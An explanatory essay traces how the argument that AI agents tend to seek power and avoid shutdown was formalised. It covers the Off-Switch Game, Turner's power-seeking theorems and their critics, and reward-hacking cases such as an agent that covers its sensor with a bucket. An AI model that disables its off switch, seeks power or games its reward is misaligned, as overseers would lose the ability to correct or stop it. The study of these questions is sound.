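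A later agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), referred to extreme scenarios in its title and included *The Superintelligent Will* in its further reading. One would expect critics to bring those scenarios back under another name if they thought *Concrete Problems* (2016) had lost something essential. The title isn't a complaint about the 2016 paper, but it suggests that some researchers wanted a more specific term than "AI safety".

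The meaning of "AI safety" has remained unsettled. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining it simply as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that this definition conflicts with how people in the field often talk, because many describe their goal as preventing catastrophes that future systems might cause. The term has allowed people worried about extinction and people worried about faulty classifiers to attend the same workshop without agreeing on its purpose.

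### Forums, forecasts and prizes

In spring 2022, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton began to study how the AI safety field recruits people and produces knowledge. They published the results in the journal *First Monday* in 2024 as *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina's term "epistemic culture" refers to a community's way of producing and spreading knowledge. In a 2023 blog post about the project, *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, Ahmed explains that the team read the founding texts, identified the research, fellowships and institutions that funders were supporting, and described what the money produced.

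They concentrated on four sites, the first of which combines online forums with career advice. Someone who has read *Superintelligence* might discuss it on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, then find a job at OpenAI through 80,000 Hours, a non-profit careers adviser. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members prioritize risks from AI.

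The second site is forecasting, in which organisations pay people to predict, for example, when a model will reach a certain score on a benchmark. If a model reaches it earlier than predicted, some in the field take that as a reason to spend more on safety. The third is research on topics such as robustness and unexpected capabilities. The fourth is prize competitions, some offering as much as $1 million in total. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that organisers increasingly held these competitions at academic computer science conferences, as part of an effort to bring AI safety into the mainstream.

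Forums provide contact with recruits, which Frickel and Gross consider important, but they mainly reach people who are already curious. A machine learning student who has never heard of LessWrong is more likely to come across a prize at a conference. Ahmed writes that a growing number of newcomers had no ties to effective altruism but still had to pass through institutions that its members and their allies had shaped.

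The study is better evidence that these routes existed than that they changed anyone's mind. Ahmed and colleagues started from what funders were paying for, so they were bound to find plenty of funded activity and could easily miss researchers who took up safety through ordinary academic work. The San Juan meeting is similarly limited as evidence of recruitment. Christiano was already working with MIRI's researchers before the meeting, so it can't have drawn him in.

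Ahmed worries that talk of existential risk could crowd out other concerns, such as discriminatory hiring software. This is nearly the opposite of worrying that the original argument got lost. But Ahmed's summary of the case for existential risk leaves out instrumental convergence, as the Times had in its account of Musk's fears. The summary is that larger models may develop capabilities their creators didn't expect, and cause widespread harm if nobody stops them. One reader asked in the comments why people couldn't just install a kill switch. Russell and his co-authors had explained the difficulty eight years earlier in their list of priorities.

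People who knew the community disagreed about its insularity. Bill Benzon, who had been posting on LessWrong for over a year while disliking much of its ideology, broadly agreed with Ahmed. SusanC, another commenter on Ahmed's post, expected the problem to solve itself as some of the risks began to look imminent, because people from fields such as computer security would join and soon outnumber the existing members. Transformer later argued that safety researchers had escaped some of academia's problems by building their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

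## How was the argument turned into mathematics?

In 2015, Russell, Tegmark and Dewey drafted a set of research priorities that included the question of when acquiring resources is an optimal strategy. Answering such a question requires specifying what an agent wants, can do and knows. Four papers did this between 2016 and 2022, the first at a workshop and the last in the main programme of NeurIPS. One deals with resources and another with off switches, while the two at NeurIPS examine how many goals would lead an agent to stay alive and keep its options open.

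### Resources in someone else's region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares presented their model at the 2016 AAAI workshop partly to answer people who thought that nobody could predict anything about a superintelligent machine. They replied that you can't predict the next move of a very strong chess program either, but you can be confident that it will beat you. They were also answering writers such as Frank Tipler, who thought that resources are so abundant that a powerful machine would leave people alone.

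In the model, the universe consists of n regions, and at each time step the agent chooses an action for every region. Some actions use up resources, some produce them, and some are open only to an agent that already has them. The agent's utility is the sum of a separate score for the final state of each region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows whichever feasible plan makes U highest. It is indifferent to region i, where we can imagine humans living, if Uᵢ is the same number whatever happens there.

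Let u be the most the agent can score in the other regions without any resources from region i, and let v be what it can score there with those resources. Suppose v > u, and the agent can collect the resources without permanently running down its own stock. Solar panels, for example, take energy to make but later replace it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch", and prove that under these conditions every optimal plan takes something from region i. This is because region i adds the same amount to the total whatever the agent does there, and a plan that takes nothing from it scores at most u elsewhere, so a plan that scores v elsewhere is better.

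The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region. If the difference between the best and worst states of region i is worth Δ to the agent, every optimal plan still takes resources from the region as long as v > u + Δ.

They illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of zeros and ones. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and can use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region of four zeros and is indifferent to another region of four bits, where the humans live. If it leaves the humans alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to get the energy to change the other two, and it finishes with two ones, so u is 2. If it burns all four of the humans' bits, it finishes with four ones, so v is 4. The humans' bits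 could therefore be safe only if the agent valued them at 2 or more.

The humans may not do much better if the agent does care about their region. For example, an agent that wants 1s everywhere will leave at most a single 0 there, no matter how much the humans valued the old pattern.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that a square metre of land on Earth receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about a hundred million joules of chemical energy in living things. To show that a machine would leave this energy alone, Tipler would have to argue that collecting it takes more resources than it yields. It isn't enough to say that there is far more energy in space, because the machine can take both. Waser had hoped that intelligent machines would find it useful to cooperate, and in the model they do, as long as trade brings in more resources than force.

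Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model keeps Omohundro's point about resources and makes it easier to see what a critic has to deny. When Zador objected in 2019 that people would retaliate against a dangerous robot, he was in effect denying that the robot would gain more than it spent by taking human resources. But the theorem covers only goals that are nearly indifferent to the region the resources come from and can use those resources, and the paper doesn't count how many goals meet those conditions. So the claim that taking resources is *convergent* still depends on informal argument.

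In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent knows everything relevant about its world and always finds the best plan, however long the calculation. It stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can barely represent self-preservation. One can add a rule that the agent loses all its useful actions if a certain region enters a certain state, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares admitted that this was a crude way to represent death. They also expected the theorems to seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious.

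### When would a robot leave its off switch alone?

In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues looked for a way to change an agent's utility function so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, a team at Berkeley, tried making the robot unsure about what it should be doing. They published the paper in 2017 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which covers the whole of AI.

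"The Off-Switch Game" was meant to test Omohundro's argument against the view that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs it to. As an example of that view, the paper cites a 2015 article on the opinions of "Facebook's artificial intelligence expert", presumably LeCun. So Russell had already co-written a formal answer to this objection when he and LeCun argued about the coffee robot.

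The game involves one human, one robot and one decision. The robot could do something that is worth U to the human, where U may be negative. The robot's only aim is to benefit the human, but it doesn't know exactly what U is. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth U.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which is worth U, or presses the off switch, which is worth 0.
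- It can switch itself off, which is also worth 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better of the other two options. If the human is rational, they allow the action whenever U is at least zero, so the first term is the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero.

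Suppose that a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner will be glad of the space, which would be worth +10, and a 40% chance that the pile contains something important, which would make the action worth −8. The options are then worth:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for a rational owner: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

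Waiting is better than acting by 3.2, which is the expected damage that the owner prevents (0.4 × 8). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The last column of the table assumes that the owner is not perfectly rational and makes the wrong choice with some fixed probability. It shows the highest error rate at which waiting is still at least as good as acting.

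| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a rational owner | Advantage of waiting | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6 | 3.2 | 35% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 0.8 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.08 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain what its owner wants gains nothing by waiting for the owner to decide whether to switch it off, even if the owner is perfectly rational. If the owner ever makes mistakes, the robot does better to disable the off switch. This isn't always a fault in the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to fit the car with a big red off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of how well the car is doing it.

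They model human error more realistically than the table does, by assuming that people make more mistakes when little is at stake. They also assume that the robot's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting therefore looks better when the robot is less certain and the human's choices depend more on what is good for them, and worse when the robot has a strong opinion and the human may overrule it. If the switch went off at random, π′ would be zero and waiting would never be better than the alternatives.

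Designers can't solve the problem just by making a robot as uncertain as possible. A robot with no idea what its owner wants can't choose a sensible action to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this gets worse as the number of possible actions grows.

They also point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, find out what U is, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in a series associated with MIRI, kept the basic set-up of the game but extended the results to any pattern of beliefs and human errors. It shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

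The model keeps Omohundro's reasoning about self-protection, since a robot that is certain of its objective has reason to disable its off switch when people might use it wrongly. It leaves out resource acquisition and doesn't compare different final goals. It also assumes that the robot's goal is to benefit the human. The chess robot in Omohundro's talk has the goal of playing chess, so its owner's decision to unplug it gives it no evidence about what it should do. Making that robot uncertain about its owner's preferences wouldn't help, because its goal doesn't depend on them.

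This changed the purpose of the argument for AI researchers. Omohundro had warned about systems of almost any design, whereas *The Off-Switch Game* treats the danger as a fault in one way of specifying objectives and suggests another. Russell's centre at Berkeley, Open Philanthropy, FLI and the US National Science Foundation helped fund the work. That fits Frickel and Gross's proposition about resources, because the new money for AI safety came before the argument's first formal paper at a major AI conference.

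### Eighteen arrangements out of 24

Instrumental convergence is a claim about many goals, but neither of these models compares many goals, and Russell's coffee robot had only one. In December 2019, a few months after the Facebook debate, Turner and colleagues released the first version of a paper that compares many. NeurIPS accepted a later version in 2021 as a spotlight, a distinction it gives to a small share of papers. In the abstract, they present the work as clarifying the disagreement between researchers who expect machines to seek power and those who reply that machines need not have human instincts.

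A small example illustrates most of the idea. An agent has two possible moves. One shuts it down for good, and the other takes it to a hub, from which it can go to any of three end states, A, B and C, and stay there. The agent is perfectly patient, so only its long-run average reward matters, and rewards collected on the way make no difference. Suppose the reward function assigns the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states, counting shutdown.

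There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the numbers. In six of them, shutdown gets the 4, so the optimal policy is to shut down. In the other 18, a state beyond the hub gets the 4, so the optimal policy goes to the hub.

Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its *orbit*. (Strictly, the orbit here also includes rearrangements of the rewards for the starting point and the hub. If all six rewards are different, that makes 720 arrangements, of which 540 favour the hub, so the proportion is still three-quarters.) They say that one option beats another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit,

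number of arrangements that favour the first option ≥ number that favour the second

"Most" can therefore mean as little as half. Every arrangement counts equally, so "most" also doesn't mean most of the reward functions that people would actually write.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (Turner et al., 2021) uses reward swaps to prove that optimal agents tend to keep their options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down or move to a hub from which it can reach several outcomes, including A. If shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with A's makes the hub the better choice. Different assignments of rewards remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour the hub as favour shutdown. The paper's theorem extends this argument to environments of any finite size. Roughly, if the long-run outcomes available after one choice include a copy of those available after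 another, a perfectly patient agent will prefer the choice with the larger set for most reward functions.

Power comes into the paper through a separate definition. Suppose that someone picks a reward function R at random from some distribution D. The POWER of a state s, which Turner and colleagues write in capitals to mark the technical meaning, is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ) × E[V*_R(s′)]

Here γ is the discount factor, s′ is the state that an optimal agent reaches next from s, and V*_R(s′) is the highest total reward it can expect from there. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into something like an average reward per step. If the rewards in the example are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and γ is very close to 1, the POWER of the shutdown state is about 1/2, the average of one random number. The hub's POWER is about 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

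In this case, the move that most reward functions favour also leads to more POWER, but that isn't always true. An appendix describes an environment in which one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, but the first move is optimal for only a third of reward functions because for the rest it is a detour. Readers who know only the title, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, could easily miss the conditions under which the theorems hold.

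In another appendix, Turner and colleagues note that POWER depends on what an ideal agent could do. By this measure, anyone buying a lottery ticket has the power to win, since some ticket they could pick would win. They suggest a version for agents with limited knowledge, in which an agent's POWER grows as it learns more about its surroundings.

### Patience and Pac-Man

Turner and colleagues apply their results to the video game Pac-Man, ignoring its usual scoring. In one position, Pac-Man will run into a ghost and die if he goes left, but he can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes if he goes elsewhere. A perfectly patient agent therefore doesn't go left under most reward functions. The same reasoning applies to many environments in which an agent can never leave the shutdown state.

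The agent's patience is important. Suppose that the agent in the hub example has a discount factor of 0.5, that the hub itself gives no reward, and that the agent collects the reward of its final state at every step from the moment it arrives. Reaching an end state through the hub takes one step longer than shutting down, which halves its value, so its reward must be more than twice the shutdown reward for the hub to be the better choice. The hub is now better in only six of the 24 arrangements, while shutdown is better in twelve and the other six are ties. Turner and colleagues do prove a result that holds for every discount factor, but it requires a close symmetry between the two options, which they describe as hard to satisfy.

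Turner and colleagues draw a fairly strong lesson about real machines. If designers plan to deactivate an agent when it misbehaves, an agent that maximises its average reward might stop them if it could. But the theorems support only the claim about avoiding shutdown, and only for an optimal agent in an environment that meets their conditions. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of others. They note that they don't yet understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else, so Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is outside the model.

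The power-seeking theorems also leave out agents that can see only part of their surroundings, and the work presenting them acknowledges that designers usually try to choose a good reward function. These limitations matter to Thorstad's argument that the theorems don't support the strong form of instrumental convergence that predictions of catastrophe depend on.

Even so, this was the first of the models to represent the convergence itself, using a method much like the one Yudkowsky had suggested in 2001. The work had some of the same funders as *The Off-Switch Game*. Russell's centre helped fund three of the five authors, and Turner also had grants from two funders concerned with long-term risks.

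*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses decision theory to examine the claim that power is a convergent goal. It finds some truth in the claim, but in many situations no suitable definition of power ranks the agent's options, so knowing that agents tend to seek power isn't enough to predict what they will choose. The claim is more useful for prediction when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

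### Agents that aren't optimal

Trained systems are rarely optimal, so a theorem about optimal policies might not apply to any system people build. To address this, Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a looser property called retargetability in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (NeurIPS 2022).

Think of a decision procedure as something with a setting, θ, that people can change. The setting might be a reward function. For each setting, the procedure has some probability of producing an outcome in set A and some probability of producing one in set B. It is retargetable from A to B if there is a rearrangement of the setting that turns every case in which A is more likely into a case in which B is more likely. If there are n such rearrangements, and they always produce different settings, then in every orbit

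number of settings that favour B ≥ n × number that favour A

In the hub example, A is shutdown and B contains the three other end states. Swapping shutdown's reward with each of theirs gives three rearrangements, so n is 3 and the formula gives 18 ≥ 3 × 6. The earlier theorems would have guaranteed only that the hub did at least as well as shutdown. The new result confirms Turner and colleagues' 2021 guess that a larger set of options would have a proportionally larger advantage.

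Many decision procedures are retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli show this with a simplified Pac-Man game that has three outcomes: the ghost kills Pac-Man, or Pac-Man survives and eats either a cherry or an apple. If the outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them. The table compares how often each procedure makes fruit or the ghost more likely.

| Procedure | Fruit more likely | Ghost more likely | Equally likely |
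|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the outcome with the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose the outcome with the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random, but strongly favour higher utilities | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Choose at random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose the ghost | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Every procedure except the last is retargetable. The fourth, called satisficing, accepts any option that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had mentioned satisficing as a possible way to avoid the dangers of maximising, though they doubted that it would be safe. The table gives some support to both the idea and their doubt. The satisficer never makes the ghost more likely than the fruit, but in four of the six arrangements it makes them equally likely, so its tendency to survive is weaker than a maximiser's. Turner and Tadepalli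 prove a similar result for quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few per cent of options. Jessica Taylor had proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximisers.

An agent that tries to minimize its utility also tends to survive, as does one that picks outcomes at random, because survival leads to two of the three outcomes. "Seek" in the paper's title therefore means less than it does in ordinary speech, since the theorem also covers a random procedure that usually ends with fruit but isn't trying to stay alive.

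### Montezuma's Revenge

For a more complicated case, Turner and Tadepalli chose *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an explorer collects treasure in a temple full of traps. The game was notoriously difficult for AI because the explorer has to do a lot before scoring any points. Turner and Tadepalli asked whether an agent would leave the first room.

Suppose the reward depends only on what the explorer is carrying after 1,000 steps, with a fixed value for each key, sword, torch and amulet. The first room contains a key, and the other kinds of item are elsewhere. If some set of values makes it best to stay in the room, then swapping the key's value with that of the sword, the torch or the amulet makes it best to leave. So for an agent that maximises this reward, at least three times as many arrangements of the values favour leaving as favour staying. If the reward can depend on every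 detail of the final screen, the ratio is far higher, because the explorer can see many more screens outside the first room than in it.

A learning algorithm can behave this way only if it can find the exit. DQN, which DeepMind researchers published in 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room. It would stay there however highly someone valued the sword, because it would never find one. Turner and Tadepalli expected Go-Explore, a newer algorithm that can explore much more of the game, to be highly retargetable. They didn't train either algorithm to check this, so the case is an argument about what such systems would do, supported by proofs for idealised agents.

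Turner and Tadepalli speculated in 2022 that better algorithms are generally easier to retarget, because people want to be able to train an agent for many different tasks. If so, the tendency to seek power should become stronger as AI improves. This would explain why a chess program on a phone doesn't act to preserve the phone's battery. No change to its reward function would lead it to do so, because it can't learn or plan the necessary actions. Similarly, they thought that training an agent to complete a task wasn't yet dangerous, because no agent of the time could have learned to stay switched on against its designers' wishes.

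It also matters whether the setting assigns values to first moves or to final outcomes. Suppose the explorer has five possible first moves, and only climbing down a ladder will keep it alive. A procedure that assigns values to first moves will choose one of the four fatal moves for most arrangements of values. The tendency to survive appears when the procedure chooses among final outcomes and can identify the moves that lead to them. This is close to Omohundro's original assumption that the machine takes actions because of what they will achieve.

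The 2022 model is the closest of the four to Omohundro's claim about systems of almost any design, because it doesn't require an agent to be perfectly rational or even to have a utility function. But it leaves out most of the explanation of why a machine would want power. It includes no owner who tries to switch the machine off, and no one who loses the resources that the agent gains. Turner and Tadepalli say that the results needn't be worrying if the AI shares human interests. For example, people might want a map-making robot to prevent its own deactivation.

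### From reward functions to trained agents

These theorems describe what happens as the reward function varies. In practice, developers choose a reward function, train a system on it, and can't be sure what the system has learned to pursue. Turner came to see this mismatch as a serious problem. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about the earlier theorems, calling the post "practically irrelevant to alignment".

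Krakovna and Kramar (2023), both then at DeepMind, tried to extend the argument to trained systems in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns some goal in training, though not necessarily the intended one, and define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. Their example is an experiment by Lauro Langosco, David Krueger and others using the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour was equally consistent with the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

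Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that the agent is patient enough, that no reward is negative, and that shutdown gives a reward only once, whereas the agent can return to some other states repeatedly. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% when n is nine. The proof again swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state.

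To turn this into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal in the set. They require that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Training therefore places no limits on how the agent's goal ranks the new states, so they can rearrange the rewards freely. If training had taught the agent to accept shutdown and the lesson carried over to new situations, the theorem wouldn't apply.

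## What do the theorems establish, and how were they received?

Turner and colleagues had written seven versions of their paper by June 2021. In the eighteen months since the first, they had extended the mathematics to more cases and made their claims about AI more modest.

### Seven versions

In an early version, titled *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and his co-authors presented their results as contradicting the sceptics and described the optimal policies of most far-sighted agents as malign. Much of this had changed by 2021.

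| | Early version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the title | Optimal farsighted agents | Optimal policies |
| Gathering resources | A theorem shows that optimal agents will usually do it | A conjecture that optimal policies tend to do it |
| Sceptics | The results contradict them | They may be right that the worry comes from treating machines as people |

The abstract changed too. In the earlier version, other researchers "are skeptical" that machines will seek power, but in the later one they "point out" that machines need not have human-like instincts for it, which accepts their claim as true. Turner and colleagues could concede this because the theorems don't depend on instincts. In the conclusion, they also warn that their results don't mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

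Up to the sixth version, the theorems assumed that the reward for each state was an independent draw from the same distribution. Turner's post about that version, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, acknowledges that realistic tasks don't fit this assumption. Even under the assumption, seeking power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In a small environment described in the post, a move that leaves the agent with no further choices has about a 91% chance of being optimal for one distribution of rewards. The later theorems dropped the assumption and compared all the rearrangements of a reward function instead.

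The softer wording fits Frickel and Gross's proposition about framing, since reviewers at a machine learning conference would probably prefer a conjecture about resources to talk of malign agents. But the softer claims were also more accurate, so the changes may have been meant only to fix gaps in the argument.

### A reference for reinforcement learning researchers

When Turner later reflected on the PhD that produced the theorems, a DeepMind researcher replied that the work had been useful for persuading people in machine learning that alignment is hard. The researcher had often referred colleagues, especially reinforcement learning specialists, to the paper to explain convergent instrumental goals. For them, a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference than *The Basic AI Drives*.

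This is fairly direct evidence that the mathematical form helped the argument spread. Omohundro's paper covers more of the general idea, but the researcher chose the newer one because of who would read it. This is only one person's experience, though, and the researcher didn't mention whether the colleagues were convinced.

Before NeurIPS accepted the paper, a critic on an AI safety forum had advised against citing it as formal proof of a core argument about AI risk. The critic had spent more than 40 hours on its various versions and counted about 19 non-trivial definitions in the latest. Omohundro and Bostrom had listed several convergent goals, but the critic could find only one in the theorems, self-preservation. Turner answered that the warning against citing the paper would have been good advice a year earlier, but that the new version already hedged its claims more carefully than most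 work in the field. The critic thought the title could still mislead people.

The critic also gave a counterexample in which a car drives down a one-way street with five parking spaces, the last of which represents shutdown. The car can stay in any space indefinitely but can never go back. The rewards for the spaces are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and future rewards count as much as immediate ones.

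| Current space | POWER | Chance that driving on is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 (shutdown) | 1/2 | – |

Each time the car drives on, it gives up an option and loses POWER. But from each of the first three spaces, driving on is optimal for most reward functions, because the best space is probably further ahead. An optimal policy in this environment therefore tends to give up POWER.

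Turner replied that the example breaks one of the theorem's conditions. The long-run outcomes available after one choice must be separate from those available after the other, and here they overlap because a car that waits in the first space can still go to the second later. Turner also pointed out that the car usually stops before the end of the street; it parks in the last space for only one reward function in five. So the counterexample doesn't refute the result about avoiding shutdown, but the broader claim in the title needs a condition that Turner agreed the paper should have explained better.

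The critic's other example was a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost moves at random. The proof requires the outcomes available to a surviving Pac-Man to include an exact copy of the one he gets by dying at once. With a random ghost, no policy can guarantee that the game ends in one particular position, so there is no exact copy and the proof fails. An optimal Pac-Man may still avoid the ghost, but the theorem covers fewer environments than the original Pac-Man example suggests, and the real world has plenty of randomness. The 2022 sequel dropped several of the restrictions, including the requirement that the agent can see everything.

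### Reward and goals

Turner later raised an objection that applies even where all the conditions hold. In a May 2023 note, Turner called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims" but said it gives a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do, and expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they already understood the problem.

Another researcher had warned Turner years earlier that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. The researcher argued that in anything like the real world, the optimal policy would be impossibly complex and take infinite computing power to find. It would be more like a cheat sheet with all the answers than like skill at a task. Turner replied that physicists learn a lot from simplified models, and that one can start with such a model and then add the details that matter. Turner later added to the exchange that rejecting the criticism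 had been a serious mistake and had made the work much less useful.

The technical problem is that reward changes an agent during training but doesn't have to become what the agent is trying to get. In a common family of methods, called policy gradients, the program adjusts the agent after each action by roughly

change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the agent's adjustable numbers, α is the step size, and R is the reward that followed action a in state s. The last term is the direction of change in θ that makes the agent more likely to take action a in state s, so a larger reward raises that likelihood more.

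Suppose a robot is equally likely to take either of two corridors to a coffee machine. It goes left and gets a reward of 1. In the simplest version of the method, with α set to 1, its chance of going left next time rises from 50% to about 73%. The adjustment would be the same even if the right-hand corridor would have brought a reward of 2, because the robot didn't go that way. Similarly, the optimal policy might include disabling the off switch, but if the robot never tries that in training, no reward can reinforce it. The robot also doesn't need to represent the reward. Training might leave it with a tendency to look for coffee, or just to turn left.

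The theorems describe which policies would score highest under each reward function, so they can't be used to predict what a robot trained with one of those functions will do. Turner added a disclaimer about this limit to the 2021 paper and came to prefer the 2022 one, which treats reward more realistically and has some chance of applying to real training. Turner thought even the 2022 paper contains the same mistake to a lesser degree.

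Turner retreated less than "practically irrelevant to alignment" suggests. Reward may still become an agent's goal, even though it need not, and an agent that doesn't pursue reward may have other goals. Turner still thought the theorems were informative about systems that choose plans by their outcomes, such as how many diamonds or paperclips they produce. But someone then has to show that training produces such systems, and what goals they have.

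### Counting sheep

Thorstad's objections are mostly independent of Turner's. One is that the theorems address the wrong stage of the argument for catastrophe. Anyone who predicts that an AI will disempower humanity has to explain why it would try and why people couldn't switch it off. The theorems may help explain why people couldn't switch it off, but they give no reason to think it would try to disempower anyone, since even an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power in the theorems' sense.

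The objection succeeds against Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but the result about shutdown is still not harmless. An AI that resists shutdown is pursuing one of Bostrom's convergent goals, and people would lose an important way to correct it. Thorstad accepts that the argument would succeed if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown, but Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture about resources here.

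Thorstad's most inventive objection is about how the theorems count outcomes. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. In the hub example, three-quarters of the arrangements of rewards favoured the hub and its three end states. If Dreamland has nine states, the agent could now end up in any of twelve places, and the best of them is in Dreamland for three-quarters of the arrangements. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland.

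Defenders of the theorems could accept this conclusion, but then the danger has an easy solution. More plausibly, they could reply that a sensible agent would see the states in Dreamland as much the same and value them about equally. A machine that wants paperclips, for example, gets none from counting sheep, however many sheep there are. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the number of available states is what matters. If an agent can treat nine dream states as one outcome, the count depends on which differences matter to its goals, and the theorems were supposed to work without that information.

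The objection doesn't show that real machines would accept being switched off. For most goals people might give a machine, there are probably more ways to succeed while it is running. But that is a judgement about likely goals, and Omohundro's informal argument in 2008 was based on it.

Thorstad also questions why it matters what an agent would do if its values were rearranged. Suppose you can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and you value these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to arrange these numbers, 18 make some crime the best choice, the same proportion that favoured the hub. Yet nobody would conclude that you are lucky not to be a criminal, or that you would be more likely to become one if there were more crimes to choose from. Your values came from your upbringing and from thinking about right and wrong, which make some arrangements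 more likely than others.

Training doesn't treat all arrangements of rewards alike, because designers try to reward good behaviour. But Turner and colleagues warned in 2021 that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Under Krakovna and Kramar's model, rearrangements might still matter in situations so unlike training that training leaves the agent's preferences open. Counting arrangements can't show whether AI systems will face many such situations or how they will behave in them.

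### How badly misaligned?

Thorstad is optimistic about what training will produce. Designers do make mistakes with rewards. In one simulation, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Agents also learn the wrong goals, as when one that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. But Thorstad argues that such cases involve very simple systems, and that a catastrophe would require far worse misalignment. The system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm.

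To support the claim that more capable systems do better, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and explained why that would be wrong.

The answer shows that designers may not have to spell out every exception by hand, as LeCun's critics feared they would. But it is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power because, as Russell had told Brooks, a machine might understand the harm and not care. Showing that the system cares, or at least acts as if it does, takes evidence about its behaviour, not just a correct answer to a hypothetical question.

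### Is it just a matter of definition?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks what follows if one knows nothing about an agent's goals. He uses decision theory to argue that some instrumental goals are convergent but power isn't one of them. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to favour keeping their options open. But disempowering humanity could close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. And an agent can prefer to keep its options open without wanting to make it as certain as possible that they stay open.

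Gallow also warns that some definitions of power make it "tautological that power would be instrumentally valuable to have". If power just means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, it is useful by definition.

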